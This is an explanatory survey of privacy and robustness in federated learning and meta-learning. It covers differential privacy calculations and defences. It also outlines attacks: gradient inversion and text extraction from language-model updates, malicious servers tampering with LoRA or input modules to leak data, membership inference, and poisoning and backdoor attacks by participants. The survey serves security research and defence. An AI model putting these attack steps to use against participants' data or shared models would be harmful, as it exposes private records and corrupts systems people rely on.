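# Privacy and robustness to malicious contributors in federated learning and meta-learning

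## How shared training works and whom it must withstand

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant (a phone, a person or an institution, often called a "client" or "worker") uses its own records to compute a change to the model, called an update, and sends only that to a server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos and typed messages on them are excellent training data but may be too private to upload. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" classifier later used the method, according to Avent, Kairouz and colleagues in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated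 Learning* (2019), and it has been proposed for health records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a list of d numbers, its parameters, written θ. Suppose there are n participants and participant i holds mᵢ records (theoretical work usually gives everyone the same number, m). In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current θ. Each of them trains on its own records by gradient descent: it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. It then returns its altered parameters θᵢ, or, what comes to the same thing, the difference θᵢ − θ. The server averages the results, weighting each participant by its share of the M records in play:

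new θ = Σᵢ (mᵢ / M) θᵢ

If every participant takes exactly one step over all its records, averaging the resulting models gives the same θ as pooling the data and taking one step. Letting participants take many steps between averages reduces the number of rounds needed. For example, a participant with 600 records who goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps before sending anything. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. Rounds are the main constraint for phones, which typically upload at 1 MB/s or less and join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi.

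Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can also produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on 600 images each and averaged their parameters. The average was much worse than either model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than the better of the two. Federated averaging starts all participants from the same parameters in every round, which is probably a large part of why it works.

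A single contribution can shift the average by any amount. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, point out that one compromised participant is therefore enough to move the global model anywhere. If n contributions are weighted equally, a participant who wants the average to equal v, and can guess the sum s of the other contributions, sends nv − s.

### Many phones or a few institutions

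Federated learning refers to two rather different kinds of system. Avent and colleagues call them cross-device and cross-silo, and give typical sizes for each.

| | Many phones (cross-device) | A few institutions (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | up to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 join a given round | usually 2 to 100, most of them in every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out during a round | almost always available |
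| Identity | no lasting identifier; mostly new devices each round | known by name, with memory from round to round |
| Usual bottleneck | communication | computation or communication |

Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and a given phone may take part once or never. An attacker who controls one phone may therefore get only one chance to send a malicious update, and its effect is diluted by hundreds or thousands of others. An attacker inside one of ten hospitals supplies a tenth of the updates in every round and can adjust the attack as training proceeds. Institutions also tend to have more computing power and technical skill than consumers, as Lyu and colleagues note. However, a server that can identify each hospital can compare its update this week with last week's, which is impossible for a phone that takes part only once. Privacy is harder to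 protect with ten participants because hiding one participant takes more noise when there are fewer of them, as the worked example below shows.

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", drops the assumption that every participant wants the same model. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning and Meta Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop starts from shared parameters θ and adapts them to one task with a few steps on that task's data, for example φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the error on task i and α is the step size. The outer loop then adjusts θ so that the adapted models φᵢ perform well, on average across tasks, on records the inner loop has not used. The participants end up sharing a good starting point, which each adapts to its own data, such as handwriting samples, patient records or speech. In the federated version, the server keeps the starting point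 and the devices report how well their adapted models perform.

### Two threats that pull against each other

Keeping records on the device does not fully protect them, because the updates sent to the server can reveal their contents. McMahan and colleagues said in 2016 that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required", and gave the example of a simple text model with one weight per word. The gradient for a word's weight is zero unless the word occurs in the text, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the person has typed. Updates of larger models are harder to interpret, though later attacks have reconstructed training records from them.

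The other threat comes from the participants, some of whom may send updates meant to corrupt the model (poisoning). In *Robust and differentially private mean estimation*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) argued that in both federated learning and meta-learning, people should be able to contribute without fear of exposing sensitive information, and the system should withstand malicious participants who insert corrupted data. They wrote that recent algorithms had addressed only one of these threats, "leaving the system vulnerable to the other", and proposed PRIME, an algorithm that estimates a mean with both protections. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, still describe the interaction between privacy and robustness as not well understood.

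Robustness and privacy defences conflict because robustness works by discriminating between updates and privacy works by obscuring them, as Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*. A server that rejects bad updates has to compare each one with the rest. If the participants have added noise to their updates, the honest ones scatter and a bad one no longer stands out. If they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum, the server has no individual updates to compare and cannot, for instance, take their median.

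Liu, Kong and colleagues accept that privacy brings robustness in low dimension, since a limit on how much any single record can change the result also applies to bad records, but they reject this in high dimension. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose honest records scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. In one dimension, a bad record must stay within about 3 of the mean to pass as ordinary, so if 1% of records are bad, they can shift the average by about 0.03. In 10,000 dimensions (neural networks have far more parameters than that), an ordinary record lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. The bad records can all lie at that distance in the same direction without being further out than honest ones, and they then shift the average by 1, a full standard deviation.

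### Differential privacy

"Obscuring" needs a definition that someone can check. The standard one is differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

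In words, whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely without that unit of data, so the observer can infer little about it, no matter how much they already know about everybody else.

An old survey technique illustrates ε. Students asked whether they have ever cheated in an exam flip a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A student who has cheated then says "yes" with probability 0.75, and one who hasn't does so with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The example comes from *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025), which reports that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and often relax it to 10 in deep learning. At ε = 10 the permitted ratio is about 22,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

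The δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails. A procedure that publishes one person's record, picked at random from n, is technically private if δ is larger than 1/n, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

Two properties make the definition workable for training. First, further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't go back to the data. Second, privacy losses accumulate predictably when a procedure uses the same data repeatedly, as training does in every round. The total for a training run can therefore be much larger than the loss for one round. For 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 10, while the advanced composition theorem gives about 1.8 in exchange for a slightly larger δ.

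How much noise does a guarantee require? It depends on the sensitivity Δ, the furthest the true answer can move when one unit of data changes. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each coordinate of the answer. The classical formula, as Liu, Kong and colleagues state it, sets the standard deviation at

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Suppose 1,000 participants each hold a number between −1 and 1, and the server wants to publish the average. Replacing one participant's number moves the average by at most 2/1,000, so Δ = 0.002. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.84 and σ is about 0.019. This noise is small for a quantity between −1 and 1. With 100 participants, σ would be ten times larger.

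Now suppose each participant sends a whole update, scaled down if necessary to a length of at most 1, which is called clipping. The sensitivity is the same, but every coordinate gets its own noise. One of the image models of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 parameters. Over that many coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 25, while the average update has a length of at most 1. The noise points in random directions and partly cancels over many rounds, so it harms training less than this comparison suggests. Still, the total noise grows with the number of coordinates, d, which is why d appears in nearly every statement of how much privacy harms training.

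The textbook proof of the formula covers only ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that for large ε the formula gives too little noise to meet the promised guarantee, and lists papers that used it in that range anyway. An audit of a system that quotes ε = 8 should therefore include how its builders chose σ. As ε approaches zero, the noise given by the formula grows without limit, although *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) proves that a finite amount is enough.

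### Who adds the noise, and what it hides

In central DP, participants send their true updates and a trusted server adds noise before releasing anything. In local DP, each participant adds noise before sending, as in the coin survey, so nobody has to trust the server. This requires much more noise. In the example above, a participant who must hide a number between −1 and 1 alone needs noise with a standard deviation of about 19, because the sensitivity is 2 instead of 0.002. Averaging 1,000 such reports reduces the error to about 0.61, compared with 0.019 in the central case. The local error is larger by a factor of √n, here about 32, so local DP suits very large populations. Snap used it to train a spam classifier on up to a billion reports, according to Avent and colleagues.

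Secure aggregation allows a compromise between central and local DP. If the server can see only the sum, each participant can add noise of about 0.61, and the noise in the average is still 0.019, the same as under central DP. The literature calls this distributed DP, but the term is used inconsistently. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, use it for a system in which everything a participant sends is private by itself, which is much closer to local DP.

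The definition also left open what "one unit of data" is. It is one record under item-level DP and everything one participant contributes under user-level DP. An item-level guarantee extends to groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Karmitsa and colleagues quote a bound by which protection at (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. If a participant has 20 records, each protected at a respectable-looking ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, the bound for all 20 together is ε = 10 and δ of about 0.44, which is hardly a guarantee.

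Xiang and colleagues make the same point with a specialised hospital, whose records resemble one another. Noise that hides each record separately can still leave the hospital's overall signature recoverable. Whether that matters depends on whom the system is meant to protect. A phone usually belongs to one person, who needs user-level DP. In a consortium of hospitals, the person at risk is often the patient. If each patient has one record, item-level DP protects patients, while user-level DP also hides the hospital but requires more noise. A patient with thirty visits on file, or with records at two hospitals, fits neither definition neatly. So "ε = 2" means little without the unit it protects, the party that adds the noise and the number of rounds it covers. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency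 NIST, covers how to judge such claims.

### What a designer has to decide first

No system withstands everyone, and most disagreements between papers in this field come down to whom they set out to withstand.

Avent and colleagues classify possible observers by what they can see. The server sees every update in every round. A participant sees the shared model in the rounds it joins. Engineers and analysts may see the results of several training runs. Once the model is deployed, outsiders can query it, and anyone who takes a device apart can read its parameters. One system can give these observers different guarantees, such as a weak ε against the server and a stronger one against analysts. An observer may also be honest-but-curious, following the protocol while trying to learn what it can, or fully malicious. Much of the theory covers only an honest-but-curious server, and Avent and colleagues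 list strong protection against a malicious one as an open problem.

All the theory discussed here requires the number of malicious participants, f, to satisfy f < n/2. If half the participants report one thing and half another, the server has no way to determine from the reports which half is honest. Even when f < n/2, the server cannot be expected to produce the model it would have trained if everyone had cooperated, so the usual goal is the best model for the honest participants' data.

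How close it can get depends on how much the honest participants differ. Papers measure this heterogeneity by G, where G² is an upper bound, at every θ, on the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. If G is zero, all honest gradients are identical, so any gradient that differs from them must come from an attacker. If G is large, a malicious update can be hard to tell from that of an honest participant with unusual data, such as a hospital for rare diseases.

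On phones, the bound also has to hold among the participants the server draws each round. Suppose 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 devices at random per round. The chance that at least half of the 50 are malicious is about 0.24% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 90%. Picking more devices per round greatly reduces this risk.

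Defences also depend on what malicious participants are assumed to be able to do. The milder assumption is that they corrupt their data, for example by mislabelling images, but their devices run the training program faithfully. The harsher assumption, called Byzantine in the literature, is that they can send any message they like. Avent and colleagues argue that a defence against arbitrary updates would also stop corrupted data, and Allouah and colleagues add that it covers hardware faults and software bugs. But the milder assumption can make it easier to combine privacy with robustness. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work in which local DP and robustness do not interfere with each other, provided that attackers corrupt their data before the noise is added and do not tamper with the noise. Whether a designer can rely on that depends on who controls the software on the device.

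Even "Byzantine" can refer to attackers with different abilities, as it does in two papers from 2026. Xiang and colleagues assume attackers who may collude and adapt to everything the server publishes, but cannot read the honest participants' messages. Islamov and colleagues assume attackers who can see the honest updates.

Of these choices, whether to trust the server has the widest consequences, and experts disagree about it. Xiang and colleagues hold that in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance, the server is a trusted intermediary that is legally accountable. Allouah and colleagues say that trusting the server may not be viable in those same two fields, because participants must keep control of their data at every stage. The answer depends on contracts, audits and who runs the machine, so mathematics cannot settle it. Large companies have a mixed record, and Karmitsa and colleagues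 cite the 2018 bug that exposed the data of 52.5 million Google+ users.

A trusted server can look at every update as it was sent, discard or limit the suspicious ones, and then add a modest amount of noise once. A server that participants do not trust must judge updates that are already noisy, or work from a sum of the updates. According to Allouah and colleagues, earlier work found that privacy and robustness help each other when the data needs protection only against the release of the finished model. They found that the two conflict when the data must also be protected from the server, and that combining them adds error beyond what each causes alone.

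## Measuring what a contribution reveals

Whether participants need protection from the server depends on how much it could learn from their updates. In the simplest case, it could recover a participant's record exactly. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies a record x by a list of weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. If g is the rate at which the model's error changes with the neuron's output, then by the chain rule the gradient for the weights is g·x and the gradient for the bias is g. As Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No More Guessing*, anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to obtain x. For example, if a patient's record is (54, 3, 140), for age, hospital admissions and blood pressure, and g is 0.02, the weight gradient is (1.08, 0.06, 2.8), and dividing it by 0.02 returns the record.

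Participants usually train on batches of records. The division then returns a weighted average of the records that made the neuron's output positive, and an average over fifty patients does not describe any one patient. Deeper layers mix the records further. Attacks differ mainly in how they undo this mixing and in how much of the system the attacker must control to do so.

### Searching for data that fit the update

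Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from an update. In its standard form, the attacker knows the current model and one participant's gradient u. The attacker starts from a random guess x, computes the gradient that x would have produced, measures its distance from u, and alters x to reduce that distance, often over thousands of steps. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

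D(∇L(x), u) + λR(x)

Here L is the model's error, D measures distance, and R, weighted by λ, penalises implausible data (for images, large differences between neighbouring pixels). Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that this objective has hardly changed since 2019.

Reconstructing data from an update gets harder as the update covers more data. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the total number of pixels in the batch. Going from one 32×32 image to sixteen 224×224 images multiplies that part of the bound by 28. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), which neural networks do not guarantee, but the experiments showed the same trend.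 The attacks also did worse on well-trained models, on batches with repeated labels, and when participants took several local training steps before sending an update.

### Reconstruction and membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a particular record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can do harm by itself. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) note in *Truth Serum* that knowing someone took part in a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. Anyone who can reconstruct a record also knows that it was used, but a system that resists reconstruction can still leak membership.

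Reconstruction and membership attacks also need different measures. For reconstruction, researchers count the records recovered exactly or score how similar the results are to the originals. For membership, Tramèr and colleagues report the share of true members that an attack identifies at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. Average accuracy would hide an attack that does no better than chance on most people but is highly reliable for a few.

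Their test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of the images. For any one image, the models trained with it tend to be more confident of its label than those trained without it, and the attacker checks which group a new model resembles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 7% of the images used to train the new model.

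Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If S in the definition is the set of outputs at which the attacker answers "member", then the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε = 1 caps the detection rate at about 0.27%. At ε = 10 the bound exceeds 100%, so it does not limit detection.

### Images and an honest-but-curious server

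Early demonstrations of gradient inversion produced recognisable photographs, often from simplified networks. Valadi and colleagues tested whether gradient inversion still works on models people would deploy. They made conditions easy for the attacker. In most tests the update came from a single image and a single training step, and the attacker knew the image's label.

| Model and training set-up | Did the attack recover recognisable content? |
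|---|---|
| Swin-T, one full-size photograph | Partly: coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T, two photographs | No |
| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, one photograph | No |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to 32×32 images | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | No in ordinary training; yes with fixed normalisation |
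| Three object detectors | No in ordinary training; faint structure from one of them with fixed normalisation |

Small design choices decided whether the attacker could recover an image from the gradient. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. In ordinary training, those statistics depend on the image the attacker is looking for, which complicates the relation between image and gradient. Replacing them with fixed numbers simplifies that relation, and some models that had resisted the attack then leaked images.

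An attack might fail only because it searched poorly. To test for this, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and, at each point, compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. For the object detectors in ordinary training, at least one random step lowered the attack's objective more than the step towards the image in 88% to 97% of the comparisons, so the objective gave a search starting from noise almost no guidance. Two of the resistant classifiers did not have this problem, yet attacks on them succeeded only when they started close to the true image. Many different images probably fit those gradients about equally well.

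They conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one". This is good evidence about the standard search, but they used one target image per setting, and the attacker had no learned knowledge of what such images look like. GradViT, an earlier attack they cite, used such knowledge and reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolution, which resemble the set-ups that leaked. A hospital consortium therefore can't rely on the result without testing its own model.

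### Text and the Google keyboard

Text can leak without any search, because a language model learns to predict the same words the person typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed this for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. They extracted the next-word model from the app, trained it on a public collection of American text messages, and attacked the resulting updates. They did not intercept any real person's upload. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that sees one participant's update separately from the others.

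The model scores each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary, and each word has its own bias. Training raises the score of the word that came next and lowers the others. The gradient for a word's bias is therefore the sum of the probabilities the model gave that word at each position, minus one for every time the person typed it. This gradient is always positive for words that do not occur in the text and usually negative for words that do. For the test sentence "learning online is not so private", the negative gradients corresponded exactly to its six words. This leak is a more precise version of the one McMahan and colleagues described in 2016.

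To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith had the updated model generate sentences using only the recovered words. They kept the sentences whose probability had risen most compared with the original model. Word recovery stayed high for updates based on 16 to 256 four-word sentences, and batch size and the number of passes over the data didn't affect it much. The reconstructed sentences improved with more passes, although exaggerating the update sometimes gave good results after one. Words outside the dictionary, such as unusual names and slang, came back as blanks, which removes some of the most identifying content.

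Suliman and Leith wrote that Gboard did not use secure aggregation at the time. In June 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues at Google, described bringing secure aggregation and differential privacy to the keyboard. Suliman and Leith's study is therefore evidence of what an unprotected update reveals, not of what Google's server can read today.

### One participant reading the others' sentences

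Another participant can also be the attacker. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes such an attack. A participant receives the shared model before and after each round. The difference, divided by the step size, is the average gradient. With n participants, the attacker multiplies this by n, subtracts their own gradient and divides by n − 1, which leaves the average gradient of everyone else. Secure aggregation does not prevent this attack, because it uses only the average that every participant receives.

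Recovering text from the average is difficult because it mixes many people's text. Language models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each one as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The best earlier method, DAGER, checks whether a candidate token's list lies in the space that the gradient spans. That space has at most as many dimensions as the batch has tokens. If the hidden dimension is 768 and the batch contains more than 768 tokens, the gradient can span the whole space, so every candidate passes the check.

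Shrikanth and colleagues get past this limit by removing what they have already found:

1. They list the tokens that occur in the text. In models with separate input and output tables, only those tokens have a non-zero gradient in the input table.
2. They assemble candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient and by how probable each sentence is under the model.
3. They compute the gradient that each candidate would have produced and check whether it is present in the average at a consistent strength across several of its tokens.
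4. They subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeat the process on the remainder, where weaker sentences now stand out.

In one test, the average covered four participants with 32 sentences each, for a total of 2,048 tokens, and the model had a hidden dimension of 768. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven further productive passes added another 49. Across all tests, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly when the average covered up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The earlier attacks that were also tested recovered none exactly. Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% when the average covered 512 short sentences, and approached zero for averages covering much more text.

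The attack requires participants to fine-tune all of the model's parameters, and the server to average their raw gradients and apply the result directly. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales the average before applying it, the attack recovered nothing, though a version designed for FedAdam might do better. Adding noise also stopped the attack at every level tested, but clipping did not. The full method works only on "parallel-residual" models such as Pythia and GPT-J, whose attention and feed-forward parts process the same input side by side. A reduced version recovered only 38 of 2,208 sentences from GPT-2, and 7 of 32 from the larger Mistral-7B. The attack is therefore a serious concern when four law firms fine-tune a suitable model together, but much less of a concern when training is spread across thousands of phones.

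### Low-rank fine-tuning and servers that tamper

Fine-tuning all of a large model's parameters takes a lot of computing resources, so many federations freeze the model and train small additions to it. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. Participants then send far fewer numbers, which seems to improve privacy. The DAGER attack, for instance, fails on LoRA once a batch has more tokens than the rank. When Guo and colleagues attacked this kind of fine-tuning, they recovered low-resolution images but not high-resolution ones.

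The benefit can disappear if the server is malicious. The server usually supplies the pretrained model, and *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that a malicious server can choose the parameters so that each column of a LoRA matrix receives a nearly pure copy of one token. A rank of 4 then reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers reveal a 16-token text. Reducing the rank to 2 did not help, because the attacker could use more layers. Recovery was nearly perfect for single texts on three of the four main models, but fell to 42–52% of tokens with 64 texts in a batch. The tampered model is useless for its official task, but the server needs only one round to carry out the attack.

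*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps the model working. The server inserts a small trainable module next to the model's input layer. The module has more neurons than the victim has training samples, so that ideally each sample activates its own neuron, and only once. The module adds the same number to every coordinate of its output, and the normalisation layer that follows subtracts it again, so accuracy hardly changes. To defeat secure aggregation, the server sends the working module to one victim and disabled copies to everyone else, so that the sum contains almost only the victim's data.

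Their main result is that the server reconstructed 59% to 79% of a victim's 800 samples, although the figure was 53% for one combination of model and dataset. The reconstructed text was almost verbatim with plain gradient descent, and garbled but often understandable with AdamW, which is more commonly used for training. The server also needs public data resembling the victim's in order to set up the neurons.

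Errors in reconstructed tables are harder for an attacker to spot than errors in reconstructed faces, because a wrong income can look as plausible as the right one. Diana and colleagues solved this problem for small, fully connected networks. In their attack, the server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds to records whose weighted sum exceeds its threshold. After some rescaling, the difference between the gradients of two neurons with neighbouring thresholds depends only on the records whose sums fall between those thresholds. The server narrows the gaps between thresholds until each contains one record, which it then recovers by the division described at the start.

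The server can also confirm that a gap holds only one record by changing the later layers at random between rounds, which alters how heavily each record counts. If the gap holds one record, the difference always points in the same direction, whereas a mixture of several changes direction. In a test on 2,048 census records held by one participant, the attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds with no false ones. An earlier attack took 20 rounds, and after four rounds it had produced about 430 false records alongside nearly 1,000 correct ones.

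Guo and colleagues consider attacks by a tampering server impractical, because participants can easily detect changes to the model. Sami and colleagues answer that people rarely check a model they download, and that phones train in the background at night. The first point seems right for hospitals and the second for phone owners. The attacks on tables and on the input layer both rely on a layer in which every neuron has identical weights, and a hospital's engineers could look for that. They could also compare the model they received with the one sent to other hospitals. A phone's owner can do neither and depends on the app, which often comes from the same company that runs the server.

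### Poisoning that makes other people's data leak

Malicious participants can also increase what the finished model reveals about everyone else. Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a ship and wants to know whether another participant trained on it. In the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker contributes several copies of the photograph with the same wrong label, and the model learns that label. If the other participant's correctly labelled copy is also in the training data, it is an outlier and pulls the model noticeably back towards "ship".

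For one such photograph, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% whether or not the photograph had been in the training data. With 16 mislabelled copies added to the training data, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the correctly labelled original was also there and at most 2.4% if it was not. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each of 250 target images raised the detection rate from 7% to 59%, with the false-alarm rate still at 0.1%. The effect was largest for the images that had been hardest to detect. Among the hardest 5%, four copies of each raised the rate from 0.1% to 43%. Unremarkable data is therefore little protection against an attacker who targets a particular record.

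An attacker who supplies half of the data, as one of two hospitals might, does not need to choose a target. The attacker could give all of their own records the same label and then identify half of the other party's records with 3% false alarms, compared with 24% without the relabeling.

These experiments used ordinary training rather than federated updates, but the attacker only has to contribute bad data once and then query the finished model, which many participants in a federation could do. Encrypting the training process does not help, because the attacker follows the protocol and manipulates only the data it contributes. Keeping poisoned data out therefore protects privacy as well as accuracy.

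### When leakage is serious

Leakage is most serious when the attacker can isolate the contribution of a few records, and a small federation can make this easy. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might expose personal data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. With two participants, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and obtain the other's update exactly, whatever the server does. The data were also tabular, so the reassuring results for images do not apply. The authority's concern was therefore reasonable, although this doesn't show that anyone could have reconstructed a patient's record, since the attack of Diana and colleagues needs a server that tampers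 with the model.

The risk of reconstruction is small when a large, modern image model trains in the ordinary way on several images at a time and the server follows the protocol, and smaller still if the attacker sees only an average over hundreds of participants. Membership may still leak. Guo and colleagues advise designers to use more complex networks, larger batches and several local steps, and to have participants check each model they receive. These measures make known attacks harder, but they set no limit on what a better attack could recover. Until November 2026, the hidden dimension seemed to set such a limit for exact recovery of text.

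## Measuring what malicious contributors can do

Malicious participants can make other people's data leak, but most research on poisoning concerns damage to the shared model. That damage depends heavily on the share of participants the attacker controls, which some studies assume is half and others one in ten thousand.

### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

The standard way to corrupt data is to flip labels. In a problem with ten classes, for example, the attacker labels images of class 0 as 9, those of class 1 as 8, and so on. The device then computes its update from the wrong labels as usual. An attacker who corrupts updates directly has more options. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack that trains the model to increase its error, then scales the resulting update to a size that gets past the server's defences.

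Corrupting data gives an attacker less power than writing the update directly, because the update must still be one that the training program could have computed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the update directly can enter a gradient of 500, which no choice of data could produce. But corrupting data doesn't require a break-in, since anyone can type nonsense into their own phone.

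Some attacks fall between the two. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), the attacker controls which records the training program uses but leaves the records and their labels unchanged, so inspecting the data would reveal nothing wrong. Training mostly on the records on which the model performs worst produces an update that looks like successful training but makes the shared model worse on new data. With at most 10% of participants malicious, this lowered accuracy by up to 8.98% even under FLTrust, a rule designed to resist poisoning. The attack requires control of the training program, so it is a threat on a phone that its owner has modified but not on one that runs the official program faithfully.

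### Lower accuracy or a hidden fault

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse on all kinds of inputs. Researchers measure its effect by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained without an attack. The operator of a real system can't make that comparison. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85% without the attack.

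A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The attacker can add the trigger, such as a small letter F in the corner of a photograph, or choose one that occurs naturally, such as a car with stripes in the background. A natural trigger is worse in one respect, because users can set off the backdoor without anyone tampering with the input. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output. Evaluations also need to report accuracy on clean inputs, but that accuracy alone cannot reveal a backdoor, because a good backdoor barely changes it.

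### One huge update, or many ordinary ones

A single participant has to guess the sum of the other updates to steer a plain average to a chosen value. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model does not need that guess. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, multiplied a harmful update by 10²⁰. Averaging it with 49 honest updates divides it by 50, which makes no practical difference.

A server can stop this by limiting the length of every update. The attackers must then send updates of ordinary size, but they benefit when the model has many parameters, as the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions suggested. Suppose honest points have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each of d coordinates. The squared distance of a point from the mean is a sum of d terms that average 1, so the distance is about √d. If d = 10,000 and the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, nearly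 all honest points lie at a distance of 98 to 102 from the mean.

Now let a fraction α of the points be bad, and place them all at distance √d in the same direction, given by the unit vector v. The average of all the points is then roughly

(1 − α) · 0 + α · √d · v

so it has moved by α√d. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the shift is 10, ten times the standard deviation of any one coordinate. Yet each bad point is as far from the true mean as an honest one. It is also about 141 from a typical honest point, which is the usual distance between two honest points.

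The bad points do stand out as a group along v, where honest points lie within about 3 of the mean and the bad ones lie at 100, so the variance is about 900 instead of 1. But v is hard to find among all the possible directions. In simulations with a million records, 5% of them corrupted, Liu, Kong and colleagues found that the error of an ordinary differentially private mean grew in line with α√d, while the error of their algorithm PRIME, which searches for such directions, stayed level as d increased. PRIME's error is of the order of α√(log(1/α)), which for α = 0.1 is about 0.15, up to a constant factor.

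The argument depends only on the overall spread of the updates, so it also applies to real updates, whose variance is not 1 in every coordinate. If honest gradients typically lie at distance G from their mean, malicious ones at the same distance can go undetected and shift the average by about αG, even if the model is small.

### How many malicious participants are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that the field had been studying unrealistic attackers. Leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and defences were designed for up to 50%. For a keyboard app on a billion phones, 25% means 250 million phones. They estimated that a device costs about $25, and an attacker must also modify each one without triggering the operating system's checks. At that price, controlling 25% of the phones would cost over $6 billion,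 and even 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. They added that people with the engineering skill to run such an operation could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

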